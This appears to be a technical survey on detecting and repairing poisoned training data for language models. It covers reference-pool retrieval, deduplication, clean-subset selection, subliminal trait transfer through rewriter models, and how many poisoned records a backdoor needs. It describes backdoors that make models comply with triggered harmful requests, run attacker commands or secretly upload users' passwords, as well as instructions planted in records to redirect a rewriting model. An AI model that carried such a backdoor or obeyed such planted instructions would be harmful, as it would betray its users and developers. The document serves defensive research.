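The table combines these figures with the chances of a poisoned match from the previous section, taking L to be 3 when all three examples are clean and 0.5 otherwise.

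| Method | Suspects with a poisoned example | Average chance of a benign output |
|---|---|---|
| Open-book, clean pool | 0% | 81.3% |
| Open-book, independent draws from a 1% poisoned pool | 2.97% | 80.6% |
| Closed-book | 0% | 67.5% |
| Open-book, clustered poison | 95% | 59.5% |

With these numbers, open-book rewriting does better until about 60% of poisoned suspects receive a poisoned example. A slightly impure pool is therefore not a problem if the poison is spread evenly, but the same amount of poison can make retrieval harmful if it lies close to the suspects. The last row is probably optimistic, because many of its suspects would receive two or three poisoned examples, which should lower L further.

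The calculation covers only poison that makes malicious writing more likely. A poisoned example could also contain a harmless-looking trigger, and the rewriter might copy it into a record that never had one.

### Tests of defences with impure clean sets

No experiment on retrieval repair seems to have measured the effect of an impure pool, but Zeng and colleagues tested five other defences that need a set of clean examples. The table gives each defence's performance with a pure set and with a set containing poisoned or mislabelled images.

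| Defence and measure | Bad images in the clean set | Pure set | Impure set | Guessing or no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector: poisoned images caught | 1 of 100 | 99.95% | 3.11% | 50% |
| MNTD: score for telling poisoned models from clean ones | 10 of 1,000 | 99.92% | 62.78% | 50% |
| Neural Cleanse: attack success after backdoor removal | 30 of 1,000 | 18.83% | 62.67% | 97.4% |
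| I-BAU: attack success after backdoor removal | 8 of 1,000 | 12.58% | 81.82% | 97.4% |
| MW-Net: accuracy after training on partly false labels | 20 of 100 | 91.18% | 81.84% | 69.99% |

When its clean set contained just one poisoned image, the frequency detector did much worse than guessing. It had probably learned from that image to treat the trigger as normal, and then accepted nearly every other image with the trigger.

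I-BAU removes a backdoor by adding an estimated trigger to some of the clean images and training the model on them with their correct labels. Neural Cleanse does something similar with more of the images. Zeng and colleagues think I-BAU was more sensitive to poisoned images because it uses fewer corrective images, so a few poisoned ones can more easily outweigh them.

Zeng and colleagues summarise these results as showing that less than 1% of poison in the clean set is enough to ruin a defence, and Han and colleagues repeated the claim for all five defences in 2026. The table supports it only for I-BAU. Two of the other tests used exactly 1%, one used 3% and one used 20%. MW-Net also kept more than half of its benefit with a fifth of its clean set mislabelled. A small impurity can still be very damaging, but how much it takes depends on the defence.

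None of these defences retrieves replacements, so applying this to repair is an inference. The frequency detector learns one rule from its whole clean set, so a single bad image can affect every later decision. In retrieval repair, a bad record in the pool affects only the suspects that retrieve it. Repair should therefore be less fragile for most records, but that helps little if the suspects that retrieve the bad record are the poisoned ones.

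### Selecting a cleaner pool

When every source is doubtful, a developer can try to find a clean subset within the data. This is easier than finding all the poison, but Zeng and colleagues found that simple selection rules can fail badly. They tested five existing methods on CIFAR-10, choosing 100 images from each class. One method picked the images closest to a typical image of the class, which it reconstructed from a model trained on the poisoned data. Against a clean-label backdoor attack called Narcissus, all 100 images it chose from the target class were poisoned, compared with 10% for a random choice.

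The poison had presumably influenced which images the model treated as typical. A developer who chooses the most typical records for a reference pool could run into the same problem.

Zeng and colleagues' own method, Meta-Sift, looks for records that a model cannot predict after training on the others. It divides the dataset into a training part, *B*, and a held-out part, and searches for the division that makes this sum as large as possible:

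Σ L(θ(*B*), zᵢ), over all records *i* outside *B*

Here θ(*B*) is the model trained on *B*, zᵢ is a held-out record, and L is the loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the record's label. *B* has to contain most of the data, and the method assumes that most of the data is clean.

Suppose six images are labeled "frog", but one is a dog with a trigger. A model trained on the five real frogs might give the dog a 5% probability of being a frog, which is a loss of 3.0. If the held-out image is a real frog instead, the model might give it 90%, which is a loss of 0.1. Holding out the dog scores much higher, so the method does that and keeps the five frogs in *B*.

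Trying every division is impossible with 50,000 images. Meta-Sift therefore gives each record a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights as it trains:

1. It trains a model on all the data for one pass, so that most records start with a high weight.
2. For each batch, it makes a trial update to the model and measures the loss on every record.
3. It adjusts a small network that sets the weights, so that records with a high loss tend to lose weight.
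4. It updates the model again, this time with the new weights.

It repeats the process several times with different random seeds. It then crops, rotates, flips and blurs each image at random, because a clean image should keep a high weight after such changes. Finally, it averages the weights from all the runs and selects the records with the highest averages in each class.

With a target of 1,000 images, Meta-Sift selected only clean images in all 12 attacks on CIFAR-10. The frequency detector caught 88.5% of the poison from one standard attack when it used such a set, compared with 89.3% with a set known to be clean and 44.9% with a random one. Selection took about 500 seconds, while three of the five older methods first had to train a model, which alone took 5,411 seconds.

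The method is less suitable for building a reference pool. The defences above need only 100 to 1,000 clean images, but retrieval needs enough records to match each suspect closely. On the traffic sign dataset GTSRB, Meta-Sift's selection remained highly precise against Narcissus only up to about 2,000 images, or 5% of the dataset. In the running example's 5,000-pair pool, 5% would be 250 pairs, leaving many suspects without a close match.

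Meta-Sift also cannot directly distinguish a poisoned record from an unusual clean one, since a model may predict both badly. The pool it selects would probably contain few of the rare records that most need repair. Deep k-NN similarly favoured typical images when Huang and colleagues used it to choose a clean set. And instruction-response pairs have no short list of classes to balance. A developer could still use a small selected set to check a larger pool, for instance by giving it to a detector as clean examples.

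### Repeated phrases and the strength of a backdoor

Matches can also do harm by repeating a trigger. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization*, argue that a language model learns a backdoor by memorising an element that many training texts share. The element can be a word, a phrase, a sentence structure or a style, and the texts can be otherwise different. They support this with a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

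error on new texts < error on training texts + √((ln *d* + ln(1/δ)) / 2*N*)

Both errors measure how often the model fails to give the attacker's label to a text containing the trigger. *N* is the number of training texts with the trigger, and *d* is the number of possible models. As *N* grows, the last term shrinks, so a backdoor that works on the training texts has to work more reliably on new ones.

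The bound only limits how badly a backdoor can generalise, and its proof assumes two classes and a finite set of models. The bound can't be used to predict how many records an attack needs, so the experiments are more informative. Wang and colleagues poisoned a collection of 6,920 film review sentences and trained BERT, a small language model, to classify them. Attacks using a trigger word or a trigger sentence succeeded less than half the time with 1 to 25 poisoned records, and more often as the number rose.

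They conclude that attacks that poison less than 1% of the data have little success, but another of their tests contradicts this. With 0.85% poisoned, or about 59 records, the attack succeeded 89.5% of the time.

This makes copying from an impure pool more dangerous than the amount of poison in it suggests. Suppose only five of the 5,000 pairs in the running example's pool are poisoned. Five records were too few for a reliable backdoor in Wang and colleagues' tests. But if those five are the nearest matches for the 90 poisoned suspects, copying them puts 90 poisoned records into the training data.

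A model should learn the trigger less well from 90 copies of five records than from 90 different records, because it could memorise the copies as whole texts. The proof also assumes that records are independent. Open-book rewriting could remove even this limit, because a rewriter that picks up the trigger from its examples would put it into 90 differently worded records.

Wang and colleagues turned the same idea into a defence. They count how many records contain each element and keep the elements that appear in more than 0.5% of the dataset. In the film reviews, this reduced 15,104 words to 368 candidates. They then add each candidate to texts that lack it. If the trained model gives the same label to at least 85% of those texts, they treat the candidate as a trigger, delete every record that contains it and retrain the model. Across 12 combinations of datasets and attacks, the average attack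 success rate fell from 93.4% to 11.2%, while ordinary accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

The method also flagged three offensive words that no attacker had planted, because they strongly predicted one label in a dataset of abusive posts. If, as Souly and colleagues found, an attack needs about the same number of poisoned records regardless of dataset size, a percentage threshold may be too high for a large dataset. With a 0.5% threshold, a trigger could appear 5,000 times in a million records without becoming a candidate.

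During retrieval, a developer could use the counting step on its own to find unusual phrases that a suspect record shares with its proposed match. An odd phrase in both records would be a good reason to reject the match, though a common one like "How do I" would not. The name of a rare disease could be harmless and still look just as suspicious, so a person should probably review these cases.

### Exact and near-duplicate removal

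Liu and colleagues tested whether removing exact duplicates would protect their retrieval system. They computed a cryptographic hash of every image and deleted pairs whose images had the same hash, so even a slightly changed copy would stay.

The attack had two versions. The "dirty-label" version reused the question's image in all five planted pairs, with text that did not fit it. In the "clean-label" version, each planted pair had its own generated image that matched the text, with faint changes to bring it closer to the question's image. The table shows how often the system gave the attacker's answer. InfoSeek is the collection described above, and OVEN is a smaller one.

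| Attack version | InfoSeek, before | InfoSeek, after | OVEN, before | OVEN, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label (same image) | 98% | 54% | 96% | 78% |
| Clean-label (different images) | 94% | 94% | 88% | 88% |

Removing duplicates had no effect on the clean-label version because no two planted images had the same hash. It helped against the dirty-label version, leaving one planted pair per question instead of five. The planted pairs' share of the top three places fell to 33%, or one place in three, so the remaining pair still came up in essentially every search. On OVEN, that pair was enough for the attack to succeed more than three quarters of the time.

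Liu and colleagues also tried searching by the image or the text alone. Both reduced the planted pairs' share of the results but also removed useful matches, so a developer can't avoid poisoned neighbours simply by making the search less precise. Without any attack, the system's accuracy fell from 95% to 35% with images alone and to 15% with text alone.

MinHash finds texts that share most of their wording. It breaks each text into short sequences, such as pairs of adjacent words, and estimates how many two texts have in common:

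J = sequences in both texts / sequences in either text

The request "please write an email asking a colleague for the meeting notes" has ten pairs of adjacent words. Changing "colleague" to "customer" changes two of them, so the two versions share eight of 12 distinct pairs and J is 0.67. The paraphrase "draft a message that gets a coworker to share the meeting notes" shares two of 19 distinct pairs with the original request, so J is 0.11.

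MinHash estimates J quickly by applying a random hash function to every sequence in each text and keeping only the text's lowest value. The chance that two texts have the same lowest value equals J. Repeating this with 100 functions gives each text a list of 100 numbers, and the share of positions where two lists match estimates J.

Comparing every list with every other would still take too long for a large dataset. The software therefore usually divides each list into groups, for example 20 groups of five, and compares two texts only if at least one whole group agrees. The chance of this is:

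1 − (1 − J⁵)²⁰

MinHash has a 94% chance of finding the text with one changed word and about a 0.03% chance of finding the paraphrase. It is therefore good at finding copies with small edits, but it would miss most paraphrases.

Embedding-based deduplication compares meaning instead, and treats two records as duplicates if their cosine similarity is above a threshold. It can catch the paraphrase, and also works on images. It would probably have linked many of Liu and colleagues' clean-label pairs, because two records very close to the same question must be fairly close to each other. If both have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the question, their similarity to each other is at least 0.80. But clean records on the same subject can be that close too, so a low threshold would remove many of them.

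Neither method is likely to link two poisoned records that share only a short trigger. If two otherwise unrelated requests of 11 words each begin with the same odd two-word phrase, they share only one of their 19 distinct word pairs. Their embeddings may not be close either, because the requests have different meanings. The phrase search in the previous section works better in this case.

| Method | Finds | Likely to miss |
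|---|---|---|
| Exact hashing | Identical copies | Copies with any change at all |
| MinHash | Texts with a few words changed | Paraphrases |
| Embedding similarity | Paraphrases and similar images | Different requests with the same trigger |
| Search for shared phrases | Different texts with the same unusual phrase | The same idea in different words |

Exact hashing takes the least computing and almost never links different records by mistake, so it makes sense to run it first. MinHash takes a moderate amount. Embeddings take more, but a developer who plans to retrieve matches has to compute them anyway.

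### Excluding related records before the search

Ordinary deduplication keeps one copy of each record because it is only meant to reduce repetition. That is not enough for repair, as the surviving pair in Liu and colleagues' test shows. If the suspect record may be poisoned, the developer should remove all of its near-duplicates from the pool.

To do this, the developer compares all records in the suspect dataset and the pool, and links any two that one of the methods above identifies as related. Records connected directly or through a chain of links form a family. If record A is a near-duplicate of B, and B of C, all three are in the same family even if A and C look different. For each suspect record, the developer removes its whole family from the pool, along with every record that shares its source, such as the same website, account, contractor or parent dataset.

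The table shows how this might work for a poisoned request about an office email. The similarities are invented.

| Record in the pool | Similarity | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Same request with a different greeting | 0.96 | Exclude, same family (MinHash) |
| Paraphrase of the request | 0.93 | Exclude, same family (embedding) |
| Different email request with the same odd phrase | 0.85 | Exclude, same family (shared phrase) |
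| Ordinary email request from the same contractor | 0.82 | Exclude, shared source |
| Ordinary email request from an unrelated website | 0.78 | Keep |
| Question about email etiquette from another website | 0.71 | Keep |

Developers should exclude related records before searching. In this example, retrieving the top three records and then removing the related ones would leave nothing, while searching the pool after the exclusions finds two usable matches. Accepting only one match from each family or source also helps, because a single compromised source then cannot supply all three matches. Three matches from unrelated sources are also closer to the independent draws in the first calculation.

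Families can grow too large if a weak match is enough to link two records. Thousands of unrelated pages may contain the same cookie notice, and linking them would remove most of the pool. The developer can strip out such standard text first or require a stronger match.

The main drawback is that excluding near-duplicates and records from the same source also tends to remove the closest matches for a clean record. If a detector wrongly flags a pair about the uncommon metabolic disorder, and every similar pair in the pool comes from the same medical website, excluding that source leaves nothing to retrieve. The developer then has to delete the pair or ask a person to review it. This is still better than accepting a poisoned match, because the developer knows which records could not be repaired.

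Excluding shared sources also does little against an attacker who posts in many places. Graf and colleagues' planted comments could appear on thousands of unrelated websites, so two poisoned records may share an author but no recorded source. Near-duplicate removal would catch repeated or lightly edited comments. But if the attacker worded each comment differently, so that they shared only an opinion about a brand, probably none of these methods would link them. Against that kind of poison, the developer would need a pool that the public could not add to, such as text it commissioned from people it trusts.

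## How poison carries over through the model that regenerates

A rewriter can poison its output in several ways even when the reference pool is clean, and each needs a different precaution. It may have learned a backdoor from poisoned data in its own training set. It may reword a suspect record but keep what made the record harmful. Or it may follow an instruction inside the record instead of the developer's.

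### Inherited backdoors, copied patterns and embedded instructions

A rewriter is most likely to have inherited the backdoor if it is an earlier version of the developer's own model, trained on an earlier version of the same dataset. In the running example, that model may have learned to comply with harmful requests that contain the attacker's odd phrase, which appears in 90 of the 189 flagged pairs. An outside model may be no safer if it was trained on text from the same websites.

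A clean rewriter can preserve poison by paraphrasing it faithfully. A false claim is still false when reworded, and a planted comment that praises one brand over another still favors that brand. The developer can tell the rewriter what to change, but often doesn't know what needs changing.

The rewriter may also treat text in the suspect record as instructions to follow. A language model receives the developer's instructions and the record as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them. Instruction data makes confusion more likely because every record contains a request. If the task is to rephrase a request for a phishing email, the rewriter may just write the email, especially if it rarely refuses, like the one Halloran and Bhatt used. An attacker could also write instructions for the rewriter into the record. Developers can mark where the record begins and ends, give the rewriter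 no access to other data or tools, and reject any output that isn't in the expected form. These measures lower the risk but don't eliminate it.

### Why ordinary poison rarely spreads through synthetic data

Developers already train many models on synthetic data, which is text that other models wrote. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, studied whether poison passes from one model to the next through this data. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on data that was 2% poisoned. They then had the model answer ordinary questions from other parts of the same public datasets and counted the answers that contained the planted content.

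Of the 15 backdoors, 13 succeeded at least 84% of the time on the poisoned model itself. But Liang and colleagues report that under 0.1% of the answers carried the poison. They attribute this to how few questions touched a poisoned topic, at most 0.24% in the datasets they examined. They also argue that planting more poison would not help an ordinary attacker, who has no control over the questions.

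The 0.1% figure is a little too low. Nine of the 21 rates in their tables are above it, reaching 0.45% for one backdoor and 1.10% for an attempt to teach the model a particular claim. All are still below the 2% poison rate in the original data. Liang and colleagues also found that some poisoning spreads through answers to unrelated questions.

Repair is probably a harder case, though Liang and colleagues did not test it. In their experiments, ordinary poison failed to spread because the model rarely received a question that would bring it out. In repair, the developer deliberately gives the rewriter the suspect records. In the running example, 48% of the flagged pairs contain the trigger, about 200 times the highest share of relevant questions that they found. If the developer rewrites all 10,000 pairs, the share falls to 1%, but the rewriter still receives all 100 poisoned pairs.

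A backdoored rewriter might not always produce the planted behaviour, because it learned that behaviour while answering requests rather than rewriting them. The closest evidence comes from DiSP, where the backdoor usually survived unless the compromised model wrote its new answers with the trigger hidden.

### Traits that pass through harmless text

A rewriter may also pass on a trait that nobody can see in its text. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) summarises the design, which in the best-known version works like this:

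1. The researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls.
2. The teacher responds to unrelated prompts, such as requests to continue a list of numbers. The researchers remove any response that refers to the trait.
3. They fine-tune a "student", usually a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining responses.
4. They ask the student about the trait, for example by asking for its favourite animal.

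According to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), student models named owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline after training on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred owls. Cloud and colleagues also used teachers that behaved harmfully across many subjects, and their students picked up some of the harmful behavior from numbers alone.

In repair, the model that rewrites the data is the teacher, and the model later trained on that data is the student. Gisler and colleagues ran the closest test to this, using GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as both teacher and student. They told the teacher to love a particular animal and then to paraphrase sentences faithfully. Some sentences had nothing to do with animals, while others criticised that animal. A second model scored each paraphrase from 0 to 1 for how well it preserved the original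 meaning, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95. Another judge later rejected only about 2% of the paraphrases they had kept.

Each student trained on 10,000 paraphrases. The table shows how much more often it named the animal its teacher was told to love than did a student whose teacher had no such instruction.

| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Critical sentences |
|---|---|---|
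| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
| Eagle | +11.1 points | +12.8 points |
| Owl | +3.6 points (may be chance) | Not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 points | Not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 points | Not tested |

The dolphin result for critical sentences is the most worrying for repair. Training on thousands of accurate paraphrases of insults to dolphins increased the student model's preference for dolphins. A developer who compared each new record with the original would have found almost nothing wrong. However, the effect was strong for only two of the five animals, and no people checked whether the paraphrases were faithful.

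The teacher also wrote every response in the student's training data. If a developer repairs only the 189 flagged pairs, the rewriter would write less than 2% of the dataset, which should weaken any such effect. Rewriting the whole dataset, as Halloran and Bhatt do, is much closer to the experiment's conditions.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why this happens. It assumes that the teacher and student start with the same weights. Let *d* be the small change that training on the trait made to the teacher's weights. On any given input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about *Jd*, where *J* describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by:

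*s* = η · *J*ᵀ*Jd*

Here η sets the size of the step. To find out whether the student moved in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes entry by entry and add the results:

*s* · *d* = η · ‖*Jd*‖²

The right-hand side can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. If the teacher's change was one training step on the trait, the student's step should also bring the student closer to having the trait, unless *Jd* is zero and the outputs contain no information about the change.

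Suppose a model has two weights and its output is the first minus the second. The teacher and student both start at (1, 1), and training moves the teacher by (0.2, 0.1). The teacher's output is now 0.1 and the student's is still 0. With η = 0.5, the student's weights change by (0.05, −0.05). The second weight moved away from the teacher's, but *s* · *d* is positive (0.005), so the student moved towards the teacher on balance.

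Now suppose the student had started at (1.5, 0.5), with an output of 1. It has to lower its output to match the teacher, so its weights change by (−0.45, 0.45). This makes *s* · *d* equal to −0.045, which means the student has moved against the teacher's change. With different starting weights, the student is mostly correcting a difference unrelated to the trait.

The theorem covers only the first step, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes it as a local result that guarantees nothing about a whole training run. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, followed a full run with a small classifier of handwritten digits. The classifier had one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits, and the student learned only to match the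 teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Without training on any digit images, the student classified 55% of them correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

The student's training steps pointed slightly towards better digit recognition 78% of the time. When Kitkana and Arora removed that part of each step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs just as well as before. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) analysed the same kind of classifier in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* and concluded that shared starting weights were strictly necessary, but that conclusion doesn't hold for language models.

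### When the rewriter is a different model

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between language models with different starting weights, which for a while suggested that a developer could avoid the problem by using a different model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offered a reason. They found that instructing a teacher model to love cats shifts its internal activity in roughly one direction, and that training a student on the teacher's text gives the student a similar shift. When they cancelled the shift in the teacher while it wrote the data, almost none of the trait passed on.

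The same shift makes the model favour cats and slightly changes which numbers it picks. The link between the two just happens to exist in that model, so training a different model on the numbers shouldn't make it favour cats. Blank and colleagues tested whether one model's shift helped to predict another model's text, and it mostly didn't, but they didn't train students on text from a different model.

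In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained students across models and found transfer in every combination they tried. They used two families of open models, Pythia (mostly 160 million parameters) and OLMo (1 billion). For each combination, they varied the training settings and counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than any comparison student did. The gains in the table are for those students only.

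| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points | 98.9 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points | 61.1 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points | 50.2 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and pretraining data | 37% | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points | 18.9 points |

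Using a different model usually made the effect much smaller, but did not remove it. In the last row, 774 students beat every comparison, while more than 229 would rarely do so by chance. The models were small, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required so much training that their general language ability suffered. OLMo showed hardly any such damage. Transfer could also be much stronger in one direction than the other, so a test with the two models swapped is weak evidence about the pairing a developer plans to use.

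Tang and colleagues also tested what carries the trait. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that preserved only how often each number came first in its responses. These still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier experiments had suggested that the signal was more fragile. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites results in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing destroyed it, although Gisler and colleagues describe the paraphrasing result as only a reduction, caused by rewording the student's prompts.

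A second round of light editing may therefore not remove a trait that the rewriter introduced. Rewriting with a different model may also fail to remove a trait that was already in the data, as Draganov and colleagues found when they had another model paraphrase every response.

Other work suggests that the effect is easy to disrupt. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of added weights. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also usually weakened or vanished when the system prompt changed between training and testing. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt it had trained on and 12.9% with none, compared with 8.9% before training.

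Tang and colleagues produced the effect in a small Pythia model while training all the weights, so it doesn't require LoRA. The finding by Nief and colleagues would do little to reassure a developer who fine-tunes with LoRA anyway. The dependence on standing instructions is more useful to know, because a developer who tests a model with one set of instructions and releases it with another could miss a trait that users would see.

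### Choosing a rewriter

The developer should first look for a rewriter whose training data the attacker probably didn't reach. This greatly reduces the risk that the rewriter has learned the same backdoor, though it could still have a different one. Separation is hard to confirm, because many companies don't publish their training data and most large models learn from overlapping parts of the web. Dates can help. If a contractor delivered the suspect pairs in March, a model that finished training in January can't have learned from them, though it may have learned from an earlier release of the same poison. Even a rewriter with separate training data can still copy a harmful pattern or follow an embedded instruction.

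The rewriter should also come from a different family than the model the developer plans to train. A model's family depends on where its weights came from, and many open models with different names are fine-tuned versions of the same Llama or Qwen release. The results from Tang and colleagues suggest that using a different family will usually weaken subliminal transfer without ruling it out. A different family offers no protection against traits that are visible in the text. If a rewriter praises a favoured company in its answers, a student from any family can learn to do the same. Models from different families may also have been trained on the same poisoned pages.

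The third precaution is to limit what the rewriter can copy from the suspect record. A developer could have one model reduce each record to a short description and a second model write the new record from only that description and the clean examples. For the poisoned pair about an office email, the description might be "help with a work email about passwords", and the odd phrase would probably be lost. The first model still reads the record and could follow an instruction in it, so the developer should restrict its output, for instance to a fixed list of topics and tasks. A looser version would give the rewriter the whole record but reject any output that repeats an unusual phrase from it.

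Such limits remove most triggers that depend on exact wording, and they make embedded instructions less likely to affect the result. They don't reliably remove false claims or planted opinions, which can fit into a short description. They also discard detail, as SemPurify's tags did with images. A description such as "diet advice for a metabolic disorder" would lose the specific foods and amounts that made the original pair worth keeping.

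Strict limits also make the choice of rewriter more important, because the less the rewriter can take from the suspect record, the more of the new record comes from the rewriter itself, along with any traits it has. A developer without a trusted rewriter can avoid this problem by copying a clean match from the reference pool, although the result then depends entirely on the pool.

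## How much surviving poison still matters

No detector or rewriter is perfect, so some poison will survive almost any repair. Whether an incomplete repair helps depends on how many poisoned records remain and how many the attack needs to succeed.

### Counting what remains

Residual poison includes poisoned records that the detector missed and poisoned records whose replacements still carry the poison. It also includes clean records that the detector wrongly flagged and the repair replaced with poisoned ones, because it used a poisoned match or a compromised rewriter.

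As before, *P* and *C* are the numbers of poisoned and clean records, and *r* and *f* are the shares of each that the detector flags. Let *q* be the share of flagged poisoned records whose replacements still carry the poison, and *m* the share of flagged clean records that the repair contaminates. Then:

residual poison = *P*(1 − *r*) + *Prq* + *Cfm*

Suppose the developer in the running example has a better detector than before. It catches 96 of the 100 poisoned pairs, about the rate that Han and colleagues report for SAGE against triggerless attacks, and wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 clean pairs, or 198. If 10% of the replacements for poisoned pairs fail and the repair contaminates 1% of the 198 clean pairs, the total is:

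4 + 9.6 + 1.98 = 15.58, or about 16 pairs

The dataset is now 0.16% poisoned instead of 1%. All four rates are assumptions, so it is worth changing them one at a time.

| Change | Missed | Failed replacements | Contaminated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 9.6 | 2.0 | 15.6 |
| Detector catches all the poison | 0 | 10 | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| Detector catches half the poison | 50 | 5 | 2.0 | 57.0 |
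| No replacements fail | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 30% of replacements fail | 4 | 28.8 | 2.0 | 34.8 |
| Detector wrongly flags 10% of clean pairs | 4 | 9.6 | 9.9 | 23.5 |
| Repair contaminates 10% of flagged clean pairs | 4 | 9.6 | 19.8 | 33.4 |

With these starting rates, the developer would gain most from improving the rewriter. A perfect rewriter would leave six poisoned pairs, compared with 12 for a perfect detector. But a poor detector can do the most damage because detection rates vary so much. *TraceGuard* (2026) compares filters on 19 poisoned datasets, where they caught between 7.4% and 98.4% of the poison on average. One filter caught 46.9% and wrongly flagged 23% of the clean records. With those two rates, the running example would still have about 81 poisoned pairs after repair.

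Contamination matters most when the developer rewrites everything. If 1% of the 9,900 clean pairs became poisoned, the dataset would have 109 poisoned pairs, more than it had at the start. Rewriting everything leaves less poison than rewriting only the flagged pairs if contamination affects fewer than about one clean pair in 2,700. A rate that low may be achievable, because most clean pairs are unlikely to retrieve a poisoned match.

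Some surviving poison may be less harmful than the rest, but the total counts it all equally. A missed pair is fully intact, whereas a failed replacement might keep the trigger but have a normal response, which could even weaken the backdoor.

### Why attack success doesn't measure the poison left

A developer can't work out the total amount of surviving poison from the trained model's attack success rate. An attack success rate of 16% doesn't mean that 16% of the records are poisoned, or that 16% of the original poison remains.

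Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that made language models run an attacker's command. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data each time. In their largest model (4 billion parameters), the attack succeeded on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, but on only 10.5% when it was a rare string of symbols. With the file-path trigger, the rate was 13.1% in a model with 0.6 billion parameters. (They gave the model 32 attempts at each prompt and counted one success as enough, so the rates for a single attempt are lower.)

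Chance can matter just as much. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (*SilentCall*, 2026) fine-tuned a model 161 times with different amounts of clean and poisoned data. Near the minimum amount of poison that worked, four runs that differed only in their random seed had attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%.

A low attack success rate doesn't show that the data is clean either. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), GPT-3.5 learned to reply with only the word "Sure" to harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack success rate was still close to zero because the model never gave any harmful information.

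### How many poisoned records an attack needs

Researchers used to describe the strength of a poisoning attack by the percentage of the data it poisoned. Souly and colleagues tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more. They pretrained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models received more text, as is usual, so the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice the usual amount. Each dataset contained, at random positions, 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger.

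At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to succeed, but 100 were not. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity, which is higher when a language model finds a text less predictable, by more than 50. The increase exceeded 200 in models trained on 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, so the percentage needed fell about 22-fold while the number of documents stayed the same.

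Fine-tuning gave a similar result. GPT-3.5 learned to switch to German after a trigger more than 80% of the time with between 50 and 90 poisoned records, whether the dataset had 1,000 records or 100,000. Souly and colleagues fitted this curve to the results, where *b* is the number of poisoned records and *n* the size of the dataset:

attack success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*b*)

According to the formula, reaching 80% takes about 32 poisoned records in a dataset of 1,000 and 37 in a dataset of 100,000. These numbers are too low for the runs the formula describes, perhaps because of rounding, but they show how little dataset size matters.

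The number of poisoned records needed depends on how the model is trained. In Souly and colleagues' GPT-3.5 tests, it rose from 20 at the highest learning rate to 90 at a sixteenth of that rate. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. The order of the records also mattered. In a Llama model, 20 poisoned records at the end of fine-tuning had little effect, but 100 worked very well.

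Souly and colleagues tested two simple behaviours, writing gibberish and switching language, as well as compliance with harmful requests, but they leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poison. In later work, *The 'Sure' Trap* reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned records in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000, while Pallakonda and colleagues never succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations, whatever share of the data those conversations made up. Their backdoor made a model secretly upload a user's passwords while doing its normal work. This more complex behaviour needed more poison, but the models and training methods also differed.

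If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned records that survive, even an incomplete repair forces the attacker to plant more. With the rates assumed above, 13.6% of the planted records survive as missed records or failed replacements. An attacker who needs 250 to survive would have to plant about 1,840, or roughly seven times as many. That could stop a contractor who delivers only a few hundred records, but it is a much smaller obstacle to someone who can post comments on thousands of websites.

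### When clean records make poison stronger

In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, extra clean data made little difference to whether a backdoor formed. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where extra clean data made a backdoor stronger.

Their main experiment uses subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael, whose name was the trigger. The lists contained no German words. The same model, without the German instruction, wrote clean lists for users with other names or no name.

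In the fixed-poison version, each student trained on the same 5,000 poisoned lists plus a different number of clean ones. With no clean lists, the student never answered in German. With 100,000, it answered in German 72% of the time when the user was Michael and never when the user had another name or none. A developer who tested the poisoned lists by training a model on them alone would have found nothing wrong.

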